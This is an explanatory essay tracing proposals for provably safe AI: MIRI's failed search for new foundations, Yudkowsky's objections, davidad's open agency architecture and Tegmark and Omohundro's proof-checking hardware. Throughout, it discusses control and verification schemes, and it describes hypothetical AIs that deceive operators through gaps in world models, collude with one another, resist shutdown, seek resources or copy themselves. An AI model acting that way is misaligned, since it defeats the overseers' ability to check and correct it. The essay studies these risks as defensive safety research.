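MIRI tried to find an alternative to gradient descent. In 2017 it started new lines of research alongside the old ones, after its picture of the strategic landscape changed, according to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*. Nate Soares explained the work in MIRI's *2018 Update*. He thought that an advanced AI built on principles like those of existing systems would be "too opaque to align in practice", even if researchers made those systems much more robust. MIRI was therefore looking for new foundations for optimization, the process by which a computer searches for something that scores well. It wanted methods that would be transparent from the start and apply as broadly as deep learning, even if they were slower or harder to use.

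This research involved much more engineering than the earlier work. MIRI built software to test its ideas, much of it in Haskell, and advertised for engineers as well as mathematicians. Soares described the goal as "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. For example, even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, but a student today need not be, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts. He thought people were still confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a task. The research might help future developers understand the problem clearly, though it would not directly show anyone how to build a safe AI.

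MIRI also decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. One worry was that a better theory of optimization could help people build more powerful AI. Soares thought it would be safe to publish something like interval arithmetic, which tells programmers how large their rounding errors might be but doesn't speed up their calculations. He contrasted this with probability theory, which eventually helped people invent machine learning. He expected the secrecy to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism, but thought it would speed up the work overall.

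The secrecy also makes the work hard to judge. Soares reported, for instance, that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling agents problem, the problem of how an agent can approve successors built to the same design. He did not describe the solution, but said a paper would appear soon, "or, at least, eventually".

In December 2020 he wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the work on new foundations had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He could not tell whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders have even less evidence to judge by, because so little of the research is public. Some staff left, and others stayed to try to rescue the work.

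In 2020 MIRI scaled back the research it had begun in 2017, and its leaders were now looking for a different plan. It still studied agent foundations, the more theoretical programme from 2014. That year it also highlighted infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoning when the true environment may not fit any of the reasoner's hypotheses.

### Policy before research

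In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research (MIRI, 2024). The main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. MIRI would keep its agent foundations team but had made no effort to expand it. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the organisation as increasingly pessimistic that people would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about governments. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that progress had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", though it still supported some alignment research.

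The most common reason given is lack of time. In 2020 Soares said he had lost hope partly because work was moving too slowly for the deadline he thought the field faced. By 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and had made it seem more plausible that someone could build a world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, and the median was nine years. Politics also looked more promising, because the public and policymakers had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted.

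MIRI put less of the blame on the mathematics. It did not cite the Löbian obstacle as a reason for changing course in its 2020 update or its January 2024 update. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes Soares calling it "flatly false" that he was pessimistic because alignment was extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. He considered alignment a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, though perhaps somewhat trickier than usual. Yudkowsky thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. MIRI did have mathematical failures. One that Yudkowsky lists in *AGI Ruin* was its failed attempt to find a coherent formula for a corrigible agent, which would let its operators shut it down.

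MIRI's reason for giving up wasn't a demand for certainty, either. Yudkowsky says in the same list that he isn't asking for "provable" alignment. He would accept a powerful AI that did one enormously useful job and had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Rapid progress in deep learning meant that a dangerous AI might arrive sooner, and made it more likely that this AI would be a trained network nobody understood. It also left less time to develop an alternative to gradient descent. In 2018, MIRI gave the opacity of trained networks as a reason for seeking new foundations, and in 2020 it gave lack of time as a reason for giving up on them.

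According to a footnote in the January 2024 update, Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by uploading minds to computers, and then leave alignment to the smarter people. So they still wanted human minds to understand the AI, as in the original plan, but no longer thought that existing ones could do so. In another footnote, their colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new priorities. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

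Most safety researchers elsewhere started from trained networks. They worked on training methods that make a network behave better, tests for dangerous behaviour, and interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network is doing from its internal numbers. MIRI said in 2020 that it was pessimistic about most of the proposals it had seen and that its own next steps were unlikely to resemble the popular ones. The idea of having AI write safety proofs therefore replaced MIRI's plan only among the smaller group who still wanted a mathematical guarantee.

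### Yudkowsky's case against plans nobody can check

One alternative was to have an AI solve alignment if people could not do so in time, but Yudkowsky thought this would fail. His reasons bear on any plan that leaves the hard thinking to machines. In *AGI Ruin*, he assumes that the first group with a sufficiently powerful AI must use it for some large act that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. He argues that people know of no such act they could carry out unaided, so the AI would have to use facts about the world that they don't know. Without those facts, people can't work out what the AI's plan would do.

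He compares this to showing an air conditioner's design to someone in the thirteenth century. They could study a correct drawing and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physics they have never learned. An AI that wanted to deceive its operators could exploit the same ignorance by choosing a plan that looked good to them. Yudkowsky concludes that no plan is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before they use it.

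Formal proofs look like an exception, since the recipient of proof-carrying code can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. Yudkowsky discussed a similar possibility in September 2021, in a long online conversation with Richard Ngo, who was more optimistic. Ngo asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that if such an AI could save the world just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, building it would immediately become the obvious line of research. He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. He thought a fairly shallow system might find the proof by combining many memorized patterns with a deep search. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence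 ruled it out.

Yudkowsky denied that "help us solve alignment" was a task of this sort. It seemed to him to require an AI that could write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he thought would be extremely dangerous to run. Ngo suspected that an AI trained only to prove theorems could become far better at it than people without acquiring goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky answered that people prove theorems with much the same mental abilities they use to make tools and manipulate one another, so Ngo was probably underestimating how much the skills overlap. They disagreed about whether the AI is safe to run while it searches for a proof, which a proof checker cannot settle.

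Yudkowsky's argument is weak against the individual steps of a finished proof, because the checker doesn't have to foresee any consequences. The argument does apply to the safety specification and the world model, which a valid proof cannot show to be right. For example, Soares and Fallenstein cite an evolved oscillator that worked by amplifying radio signals from nearby machines. With a model that left out radio waves, engineers could have proved that those machines had no effect on it.

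A world model written by people has gaps wherever their knowledge does, and an AI that knows more physics than they do could find a plan that is safe in the model but harmful in reality. Wide margins for error would help against small inaccuracies, but not against an effect that nobody thought to include. If the AI writes the model, it may leave fewer gaps, but people then have to judge whether the model is true. This is somewhat easier than judging a finished plan, because they can check the model piece by piece and compare its predictions with measurements before anyone acts on it. But a deceptive AI could write a model that is accurate only where people are likely to test it. The specification has a similar weakness, because an AI might notice a harmful outcome that technically satisfies it before the reviewers do.

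How much this matters depends on the task. Proving that a program stays within its own memory requires a model of a processor, and engineers have good ones. Proving that a plan to stop all dangerous AI projects would do no serious harm would require a model of nearly everything the plan might affect, including people's reactions to it. Yudkowsky thought survival required an act on that scale. Anyone who thinks many smaller safeguards could be enough has more reason to value the proofs that people can already state clearly.

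## The open agency architecture, 2022 to 2023

In December 2022 David Dalrymple, a mathematician who goes by davidad, published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The post proposes a kind of AI system that could help people end the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody might build an AI that causes a global catastrophe. The system should not create catastrophic risks of its own, and a proof would back up the attempt. The post is short and hard to follow, and he labelled it an early draft. In April 2023 Kolly and Segerie published a longer explanation, *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, based on conversations with him.

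Kolly and Segerie trace the architecture's name and many of its broad ideas to the "open agency model" of Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford. Drexler contrasts his model with the usual picture of a dangerous AI, a single agent that makes its own plans in secret and carries them out. In an open agency, some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, and others carry out the chosen plan step by step, with a budget and a schedule. People already build factories and develop drugs in roughly this way. A very capable AI could fill any of these roles. Drexler hoped that separating them would make imperfect safety techniques more effective and their failures less catastrophic. Unlike davidad's architecture, Drexler's model does not require proofs.

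davidad's plan separates three main stages: learning about the world and what people want, deciding what to do, and doing it. For the water tank, engineers would first measure the pump and agree on the limits, then work out when to switch it on and off, and only then run it.

### How a policy gets approved

A policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation it might meet. Suppose several governments want one for stopping pandemics. Under davidad's plan, it would come about like this:

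1. AI services called modellers draft a formal model of how diseases spread, how vaccines work and so on, using scientific data and people's ideas. People review the drafts much as programmers review each other's code. Some modellers look for sequences of events that the model allows but experts would find very surprising, since these may reveal mistakes. Special software records each change, who has approved it and where reviewers disagree.
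2. Other AI services, called elicitors, help people express their wishes as conditions in the model's language. Some elicitors look for outcomes that meet every condition but that people would hate, such as ending infections by locking everyone indoors for good. People can then add whatever condition was missing.
3. A planner practises in the model by trial and error and proposes policies. A verified simulator searches for ways the current policy could go wrong, with proven bounds on how bad the results could be, and the planner trains on what it finds.
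4. A bargaining program works out how much each stakeholder would gain from each policy. It selects one that nobody could improve for one stakeholder without making another worse off.
5. The stakeholders receive reports on this policy and on what would probably happen without it, and decide together whether to use it.
6. The approved policy makes the high-level decisions and leaves detailed work to programs with short time limits. Kolly and Segerie suggest a week for the main policy and a minute for each of the smaller programs.

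*Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture* (May 2023), by Turan, Collins and colleagues including davidad and Segerie, proposed a method for the bargaining that is named after the mathematician John Nash. The method multiplies the stakeholders' gains over what they would get without an agreement, and chooses the policy with the highest product. With two stakeholders, gains of 4 and 4 (a product of 16) beat gains of 8 and 1 (a product of 8), although 8 and 1 add up to more.

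In davidad's plan, people have to understand the world model and the conditions, but not the planner or the policy. The rules of Go, for example, fit on a page, but nobody fully understands how the best programs play it. So davidad thought that people could discard the parts of a learned world model they didn't understand and still have a useful model, but that doing this to a policy would ruin it. MIRI had wanted people to understand the AI itself, whereas davidad wanted them to understand the world it acts on and have a computer check the AI.

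This also avoids the need to define "planning to deceive" in terms of a trained network's internal numbers, which nobody can do. The conditions in davidad's plan are about what happens in the world model, and the check covers the whole network, including the parts that nobody can interpret. If the network would behave badly in some unusual situation, the policy fails the check, whether the cause is a hidden goal or an ordinary mistake, provided the world model includes that situation and the conditions count the behaviour as bad.

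### Testing against several models at once

Experts often disagree about how the world works, and sometimes nobody has good grounds for saying how likely each theory is to be right. This is called Knightian uncertainty. To represent it, davidad uses a set of probability distributions, and he wants a policy to pass its test under every distribution in the set.

Suppose a policy may fail with a probability of at most 1%, and experts have three models of what it would do.

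| Model | Probability that the policy fails |
|---|---|
| A | 0.1% |
| B | 0.3% |
| C | 2% |
| Average of the three | 0.8% |
| Worst of the three | 2% |

The policy passes on the average and fails in the worst case. The average also depends on how much weight each model gets. If A and B share the remaining weight equally, the policy passes as long as C has less than about 44% of the weight, so whoever sets the weights may decide the result. The worst-case test needs no weights. If K is the set of distributions, the policy has to satisfy

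`P(failure) ≤ 1% for every P in K`

The sets in davidad's plan are convex, meaning they also contain every weighted mixture of their members. This does not change the worst case here, because no mixture of the three models gives a failure probability above 2%. As davidad points out, convex sets of distributions were also central to Christiano's 2013 work with Yudkowsky and others on an agent's trust in its own probabilities.

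In later comments, davidad gives an example of a belief that no single distribution can express. A gambler can bet on heads, on tails, or on a roll of a twenty-sided die that wins 45% of the time. Someone who can predict the gambler's choice arranges for the coin to land on the other side, so either coin bet would lose and the gambler should choose the die. But any single probability for heads makes either heads or tails at least 50% likely, so one of the coin bets always looks better than the die. With a set containing every possible probability for heads, the gambler correctly chooses the die, because the worst case for each coin bet is certain loss.

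Under the worst-case test, adding a model to the set can only make a policy harder to approve, and with enough strange models no useful policy will pass. If the set has too few models, the real world may be unlike any of them. Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that the method does not help with possibilities that nobody has thought of.

### AI may affect the cost of a check but not its result

Checking a policy against all these models would be an enormous calculation, and davidad wanted very capable AI to speed it up. He required that the AI's suggestions affect only how long the check takes, not whether its result is correct.

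Branch and bound is one method that meets this condition. Suppose a drone delivering vaccines must crash on no more than 1% of flights at any wind speed up to 20 metres per second. The checker first calculates a cautious upper limit on the crash rate for the whole range and gets 3%. The true rate may still be below 1%, so the checker splits the range at 10 metres per second and calculates a limit for each half. It gets 0.4% for the lower half, which is low enough, and 1.4% for the upper half. It then splits the upper half at 15 and gets limits of 0.7% and 0.9%. The proof is complete because the limit is now below 1% at every wind speed in the range.

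The checker might need thousands of pieces instead of three if the splits are badly chosen, so an AI can save a lot of work by suggesting where to split. But the checker calculates each limit itself, so no suggestion can make it accept a piece whose limit is above 1%. A hostile AI in this role could at worst prevent people from getting a proof.

People would need to understand the checker, which would itself have to be proven correct, but not the proofs it accepts. Proof-carrying code uses the same principle on a far smaller scale. The arrangement also gives the AI systems few opportunities to collude against people. Drexler had convinced davidad that good design and a large number of systems could make collusion very unlikely. But davidad agreed with Yudkowsky that in a contest between just two AIs, such as a debate with a human judge, collusion would become almost certain as the AIs grew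 more capable.

This rule protects only the check, so people still have to review the world model and the conditions for mistakes. As evidence that people can review formal text on a huge scale, davidad cited Google's billions of lines of code, each of which at least three people had reviewed. The comparison is limited, however, because programmers can also find mistakes by running their code, while nobody can test a pandemic policy on the whole world before adopting it. He also warned reviewers not to rely on a language model's explanation of the formal text, because such explanations are often untrue.

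### What has to be true for the plan to work

According to davidad, the plan would work if four hypotheses were true. He found all of them plausible, at least compared with the assumptions behind other long-term safety plans.

The scientific sufficiency hypothesis is that people can build a world model accurate enough for the task, and that they can collectively understand it as well as they understand existing science. Kolly and Segerie compare the model to a combination of Google Earth and two video games. The model would describe the world at several scales, adding the laws of chemistry to its picture of a room only when someone was doing an experiment there. It would leave out physics below the level of quantum chemistry, because a policy that passed the check would be too cautious to take risks with physics experiments.

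This is probably the least certain of the four. As far as Kolly and Segerie knew, nobody had run a simulation based on infra-Bayesianism, the framework for sets of distributions that davidad wanted to use. Vanessa Kosoy, one of its inventors, said that only three people fully understood the main writings on it, which is a problem for a plan that needs many experts to review the model line by line. Starting from quantum chemistry would also take a lot of computing power. One commenter with years of practical experience wrote that simulating a cube one nanometre across could take hundreds of processor cores days.

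The model-checking feasibility hypothesis is that people can train policies that a verified program can check in this way, and can do so soon enough for the major AI developers to prefer this method. Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. Researchers had also proved properties of programs that play Atari games. But checking a policy also means checking what it would do in its environment, and in 2023 this worked only in simple environments. Checking becomes harder both with larger networks and with more complex environments, such as a world with hospitals and governments.

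The time-bounded optimisation thesis, of which davidad was "pretty confident", is that developers can train capable systems to finish by a deadline and avoid permanently locking in the future. For example, they could score a program in training by adding 10 points for each day of useful work in its first week and subtracting 100 for each day it keeps running afterwards. The best-scoring policies will shut down by the end of the week. A deadline avoids the trouble MIRI had with shutdown buttons because nobody has to press anything. But people can't use it to stop the program early, and a powerful system could do permanent damage in a week.

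The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that people can write a list of understandable conditions that would very probably keep humanity safe if a policy met them all. Each condition gives a possible future a score of zero or less, where zero means no violation. The hypothesis also requires existing science to be good enough to keep all the scores close to zero. Kolly and Segerie give davidad's comparison with hearing, in which someone who knows nothing about music can still protect an audience's ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

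The comparison makes the task look easier than it is. People know how loud noise damages ears, and one number captures most of the danger. A policy that greatly influences the world could do harm in many unrelated ways, and the list has to cover all the serious ones. The risk also grows the longer the policy runs. Kolly and Segerie report that davidad was optimistic about finding conditions that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution. But his own post had suggested that the main policy might run for decades, and Kolly and Segerie thought this could be risky if the list was incomplete.

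If any of the four hypotheses were false, davidad expected people to find out before deploying anything, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is a reasonable hope for model checking, because if model checking doesn't work, there will be no proof and no approved policy. It is much less convincing for the world model and the list of conditions. If either has an unnoticed gap, the checker can still produce a valid proof, and everything will look fine until the policy is running.

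### A smaller promise than Friendly AI

Proponents of Friendly AI wanted a system whose goals were good and would stay good. davidad instead wanted proof that, for a limited time, a particular policy would very probably cause none of the harms on a list.

He would have preferred AIs that people could trust as virtuous moral agents. But he doubted that anyone would learn how to build them before somebody built AGI, and he wanted a defensive system that required less moral insight. He looked for a property Q somewhere between two extremes:

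`every principle humanity would endorse on ideal reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone`

The arrows mean that anything satisfying the property on the left also satisfies the one on the right. There is a lot of room between the extremes, and davidad thought Q might include a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to live at least as well as before. He compared this to law, which has reduced harm by drawing clear lines around things that are definitely bad, without settling what a good life is.

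His main idea for defining Q came from work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on boundaries. A person, a cell or a country has an inside and an outside, which affect each other only through the boundary between them. A condition could forbid the AI to break through such boundaries. The AI could then protect people from violence and pandemics, which come from outside, but it probably could not cure cancer, because cancer grows inside a person's boundary. So a policy could meet every condition and still leave a great deal of suffering unrelieved.

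The AI researcher Stuart Russell had also argued for AI that is provably beneficial. In a Q&A he posted under his own proposal, davidad compared the two ideas and saw many similarities. He had once criticised Russell by arguing that nobody could use a formal model to prove anything about the real world, because a map is not the territory. He had since come to think that people could make good enough maps, though they would probably need sets of distributions to do it. He also preferred to learn people's wishes through conversation, whereas Russell wanted AI to infer them from behaviour. And he didn't think the AI needed to learn very much about human values to get people through the dangerous period.

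### Strawberries on a plate

A comment under davidad's post, apparently by Nate Soares of MIRI, restates part of the plan as a way to solve a standard test problem. The problem is to get an AI to put two strawberries that are identical at the level of cells, but not molecules, on a plate and do nothing else of importance. This would take extremely advanced technology, so the AI has to be powerful, but it also has to stop when the job is done.

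In the commenter's version, people make a "herculean effort" to build a model they understand, with quantum chemistry at the lowest level and strawberries and plates at the highest. They interpret the model cautiously, as a convex set of models that they hope contains something close to reality. They then write down the claim that a policy puts the strawberries on the plate and has no other large effect, with fairly high probability in every model in the set. An untrusted but very capable system searches for a policy and a proof that the claim holds for it.

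The set has to be the right size. For any harmful trick an AI might try, it needs at least one model in which the harm is visible, so that the policy fails. But it can't contain every conceivable disaster. Heat, for example, is the random motion of molecules, and no policy could pass if it had to succeed however they happened to move. The checker can use ordinary probability to ignore such freak events. The commenter thought that if this balance was possible, a tiny example should demonstrate it, and reported that davidad seemed to agree and had it on his list of things to show.

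The comment mentions two "obvious difficulties". One is that finding such a policy is more or less the task of building and aligning an AGI. The other is that anything able to find it puts "adversarial pressure" on the theorem, even if the searcher has no bad intentions. Suppose that among a billion candidate policies, 10 do the job safely and 90 are harmful but pass because of some error in the models. Fewer than one in ten million candidates are harmful and pass, so a random pick from all the candidates would almost never be one of them. But a searcher that picks at random from the policies that pass will return a harmful one nine times out of ten, and a searcher that wanted to cause harm could return one every time.

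Part of davidad's answer was that the models would contain few errors of the dangerous kind. In a reply to another commenter, he discussed whether an AI could study people's best theory and work out that the real laws must be different. He expected few such cases, because existing data can't settle most open questions in physics, even for an extremely intelligent reasoner. The planner would also learn about the world only through the model that people had reviewed. This helps against an AI that discovers new physics, but less against familiar physics that people forgot to include, such as the radio signals in the oscillator example. A planner whose model leaves out radio can't plan to use it, but its policy might still have effects that involve it.

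### Whether one part contains the whole problem

Soares had already made a more general objection in July 2022, five months before davidad's post, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He answered an imaginary Eric Drexler, who wanted to divide AI into separate services, none of them a dangerous agent. Soares expected that either the services would lack the core of intelligence and be too weak to matter, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring back the entire alignment problem. He thought such plans tried to get around the central problem without solving it.

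Because davidad expected Soares to say the same about the open agency architecture, he posted the passage under his own proposal and replied to it. He accepted that one part, the planner, would contain "enough AGI". People would direct it at the right objective by writing formal specifications and checking its policies against them. He also did not mind being accused of getting around the central problem, if that problem was building a system to which humanity could happily defer forever. In his view, the plan was a compromise, and people would eventually need something more ambitious.

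Another commenter thought this set the bar too high. They saw the central problem as building a system that gains a lot of understanding people don't have, enough to do something impressive in the real world, without killing people. By this definition, the problem might arise as early as the modelling stage. But davidad thought the modellers would mostly organise science that people already understood, and that the ingenuity would go into engineering, which was the planner's job.

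This reply is strongest for a finished policy, since the checker can reject it however clever the planner was. But developers have to train and run the planner safely before there is a policy to check. Limiting what it can learn and output would help. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that even an AI built to prove theorems might acquire dangerous abilities, and a planner that designs interventions in a detailed model of the world seems considerably more dangerous.

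Kolly and Segerie quote Soares as doubting that davidad's technical hopes would work out, but adding that few people had both technical hopes and a plan that might be feasible if those hopes worked out.

### Cost and timing

Davidad agreed that building the world model would be one of the largest scientific projects in history, but he thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The work would involve AI reading about 2 million scientific papers, only a handful of them crucial. Kolly and Segerie thought that an AI that could quickly program something like Microsoft Flight Simulator would be close to being able to build the world model.

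One commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post found the cost estimate very implausible and doubted that anyone could use the approach to build and run a provably safe robot factory, which seemed about the least that a useful AI should be able to do. The AI might also exploit a computer security flaw that nobody knows about. To prevent this, people would have to prove all the relevant software secure, or have the model treat any unusual use of a computer as a possible attack, which would rule out a lot of useful work.

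The plan had a fast schedule, with the first experiments due in the third quarter of 2023. One was a version of the video game Super Mario that used sets of distributions in place of ordinary probabilities. Projects inside AI companies would follow by the end of that year. The leading companies would formally commit to the plan in late 2024 or 2025, or by 2028 at the latest, and an international consortium would be building the system by 2029.

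Kolly and Segerie called the plan crazy, but they said the same about the difficulty of the problem and wanted people to pursue the plan. Their main worry was that dangerous AI could arrive before the defence against it. They thought that AI able to build the world model would be more capable than AI that could publish papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and they expected AI at that level to be able to improve itself. Companies might have to stop training larger models for at least a year while the work went on, and any company that refused would gain an advantage.

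In reply, davidad argued that the bargaining stage gave companies and governments a reason to join. They might prefer a coalition that could show how everyone would share the benefits to a race that even the winner might not survive. Different companies were also good at different parts of the system, so they could divide the work as countries did for the International Space Station. But somebody would have to decide who takes part in the bargaining and how much each party counts. Kolly and Segerie list countries, religions, companies and future generations among the candidates, and the bargaining program cannot determine which of them to include.

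Turan and colleagues wanted to start with much smaller decisions, such as how a group should divide a budget. The formal part is easy, since each proposal gets an amount of zero or more and the total must not exceed the budget. At first, the "world model" could be a panel of experts writing down the results they expected from each choice. Meanwhile, davidad took the larger plan to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In March 2024 he marked his original post as largely out of date because his programme there, Safeguarded AI, had replaced it.

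## Tegmark and Omohundro's case for provably safe systems, 2013 to 2023

The idea that AI systems could prove one another safe is about ten years older than davidad's plan. Omohundro outlined it in a set of slides, *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), and developed it in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013). MIRI was then at its most active on formal proof. Tegmark and Omohundro published *Provably Safe Systems* in September 2023 and named the 2013 paper as one of its sources.

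### Omohundro's scaffolding

Omohundro's slides describe a robot whose only goal is to beat highly rated chess players. Like the agents in MIRI's 2014 agenda, it would resist attempts to turn it off or change its goal, and it would try to get more computing power and make more copies of itself. Omohundro expected rational systems with other goals to develop the same drives unless their designers were very careful. But he thought safe design had many subtle aspects and smarter systems would need deeper analysis, so people would need AI to help make AI safe.

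Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, compares his solution to the way ancient builders made stone arches. A finished arch is stable, but a half-built one is not, so the builders laid the stones over a wooden form and took the form away at the end. The first AI systems would be the wooden form. The slides give the order of work:

1. People build a first system, S1, on ordinary hardware and prove that it stays within strict limits.
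2. S1 helps to design a "global immune system", a social contract for AI systems, and mathematical descriptions of what people want.
3. S1 designs hardware that is easier to model exactly, and a second system, S2, with fewer restrictions but stronger guarantees.
4. S2 improves on these designs and produces S3, and so on.

Whoever creates a system also proves it safe, so after S1 the machines write the proofs.

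In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, Omohundro (2013) suggests modest limits for early systems. Such a system would run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably in specified conditions, and improve itself only in ways that keep these limits in place. It could also shut itself down whenever anything in its environment left a narrow range. In principle, designers could impose such limits on a system with any goals. For example, a chess robot whose goals lead it to seek more computers is much less dangerous if it can't get them.

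MIRI wanted an AI to prove that its successor would act well in situations nobody could foresee, which led to the Löbian obstacle. It is easier for S1 to prove only that S2 never uses more than a fixed amount of memory, because that is a property of one program and S1 can prove it without trusting S2's reasoning. The harder problem would probably return at later stages, when the systems had so much freedom that a short list of limits could no longer keep people safe.

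Omohundro thought it was dangerous to restrain a system that was trying to break free. "Theorems are only as good as the models they are based on", he wrote, and such a system would look for situations in which the model was wrong. Cryptographers knew this problem well from cases such as a recent attack in which one virtual machine stole a decryption key from another on the same computer. The two were apparently separate, but the attack used information from the processor's instruction cache. Omohundro therefore wanted a system to have goals that led it to obey its limits, as well as an outside proof that it would. The goals were not enough by themselves, because the system might fail to find a way to obey, or might interpret a limit differently from the people who set it.

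He also expected less from proof in the physical world than inside a computer. A cosmic ray can flip a bit of memory, so the best anyone can prove about a physical machine is that it is very unlikely to fail. Engineers can make failure less likely with redundancy. For example, the Univac I, an early computer, did every calculation on two separate arithmetic units and compared the results.

### Replacing the network with code

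By 2023, language models could write useful code, and Tegmark and Omohundro proposed giving AI most of the work. Producing a program with a safety proof takes four steps: discovering an algorithm, specifying what the program must do, writing the program, and proving that it meets the specification. People traditionally did all four. Under the plan, they would write only the specification, with AI helping to make sure it is complete.

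Sorting a list of numbers is a simple example. A neural network first learns to sort from examples. People specify that the output must contain exactly the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. An AI system works out the method the network has learned, writes it as an ordinary program, and proves that the program meets the specification for every possible list. Without the requirement that the output contain the same numbers, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

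People then use the program and leave the network in the laboratory. Tegmark and Omohundro knew this part of their plan was controversial. In davidad's plan, the policy could be a network that nobody understood, as long as a verified program could check it. Tegmark and Omohundro thought the inner workings of language models were "far too messy" to verify easily, and that people would lose little by replacing them.

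Tegmark and Omohundro expected no loss of performance from replacing a trained network with conventional software, because they thought networks were exceptionally good only at learning. Gradient descent guides a network's training, but nothing comparable guides a search through all possible Python programs, whose number grows exponentially with their length. Once trained, however, a network is just one way of doing many calculations in parallel, and conventional software can do them about as efficiently.

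Tegmark and Omohundro proposed two ways to get the code. In one, the AI writes down what it knows, as a physicist can write down the laws that govern a falling object. Humans are the only species that can do this fairly well, so the two worried that an AI might need to reach human level first, which could be too late. In the other, a second AI works out the trained network's algorithm from its internal numbers, which would automate the work of interpretability researchers.

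### Hardware that refuses to act without a proof

Proof-carrying code protects only recipients who check the proof, and someone who wants to misuse an AI has no reason to check. Tegmark and Omohundro also did not think that careful companies could keep powerful models away from such people. After Meta gave academic researchers access to one of its language models, somebody leaked the model within a week. An anonymous hacker altered another freely available model to make "Chaos-GPT", whose goal was to destroy humanity.

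They therefore wanted to build the restrictions into machines. Provably compliant hardware can be proven to meet a formal specification. Their examples include a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI) that will not run code without a proof, and a plane that will not fly into buildings. A provable contract is a secure device that allows a physical action only after checking that the action complies with a formal rule. It resembles the "smart contracts" on blockchains, which release a payment when certain conditions are met, but it can control a drone or a factory.

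A DNA synthesiser with a provable contract might require customers to submit each sequence with a digital signature and a proof that the sequence meets the safety rule. A tamper-resistant chip in the machine would check both, and the machine would not start without the chip's approval. Nobody could get a forbidden sequence by bribing or blackmailing the technician, because the technician couldn't override the chip.

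Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it, and spread it with drones. In a world with provable contracts, the design software would not produce anything it couldn't prove safe for humans, the GPUs would not run uncertified software, and the DNA synthesiser and drones would require proofs too. The terrorists would have to get past every one of these checks to succeed.

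A proof that a molecule is "safe for humans" would need a model of human biology that nobody has. But some of the other rules they suggest are much easier to state:

- an AI that stops running after a set date;
- an AI that runs only in certain places;
- GPUs that need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working, so that a regulator can shut down every AI that depends on them by no longer issuing tokens.

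These rules resemble the limits Omohundro proposed in 2013 for early systems, except that the chip enforces them. The rules don't require anyone to define human values. Tegmark and Omohundro answer the objection that nobody can yet formalise "Don't harm humans" by arguing that proofs of simpler properties, such as computer security, would already make people much safer.

Tegmark and Omohundro left the harder questions to what they called provable meta-contracts, which would govern how other contracts could change. One meta-contract might set out a voting procedure, and the highest-level one might contain basic human values that every contract has to respect. They wanted to protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, followed by GPUs, the factories that make them and their supply chains.

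The scheme needs very wide adoption, and Tegmark and Omohundro would require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to take part. They compare it to drug regulation, in which a company must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a medicine. Tegmark (2023), in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, suggested making it illegal to build AGI without quantitative safety bounds. But drug regulation can work in one country even if others have none. Under this scheme, dangerous software could still run on chips from a large manufacturer that ignored the rules, or on a big enough stock of older chips.

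The hardware also has to withstand physical attack. Some secure devices erase their cryptographic keys when they detect tampering, and Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that a laboratory might similarly destroy its dangerous materials. They acknowledge that an attacker could then disable a device just by triggering its tamper detection.

### What people still have to understand

A proof about a powerful AI's code could be far too long for anyone to read, but Tegmark and Omohundro argue that "humans don't need to discover the proof, understand it or verify it". People have to understand the specification and the program that checks the proof. Metamath, a formal language for mathematical proofs, has a checker of only 300 lines of Python, and the checker's running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

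Finding the proof means searching through an enormous number of candidates. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become good at this, as it had at searching through possible moves in chess and Go. Breaking a proof into parts makes the search much smaller. If every extra line doubles the number of possible proofs, a search for a 40-line proof has about a trillion candidates. If an AI can find a halfway point that splits it into two 20-line proofs, the two searches together have only about 2 million.

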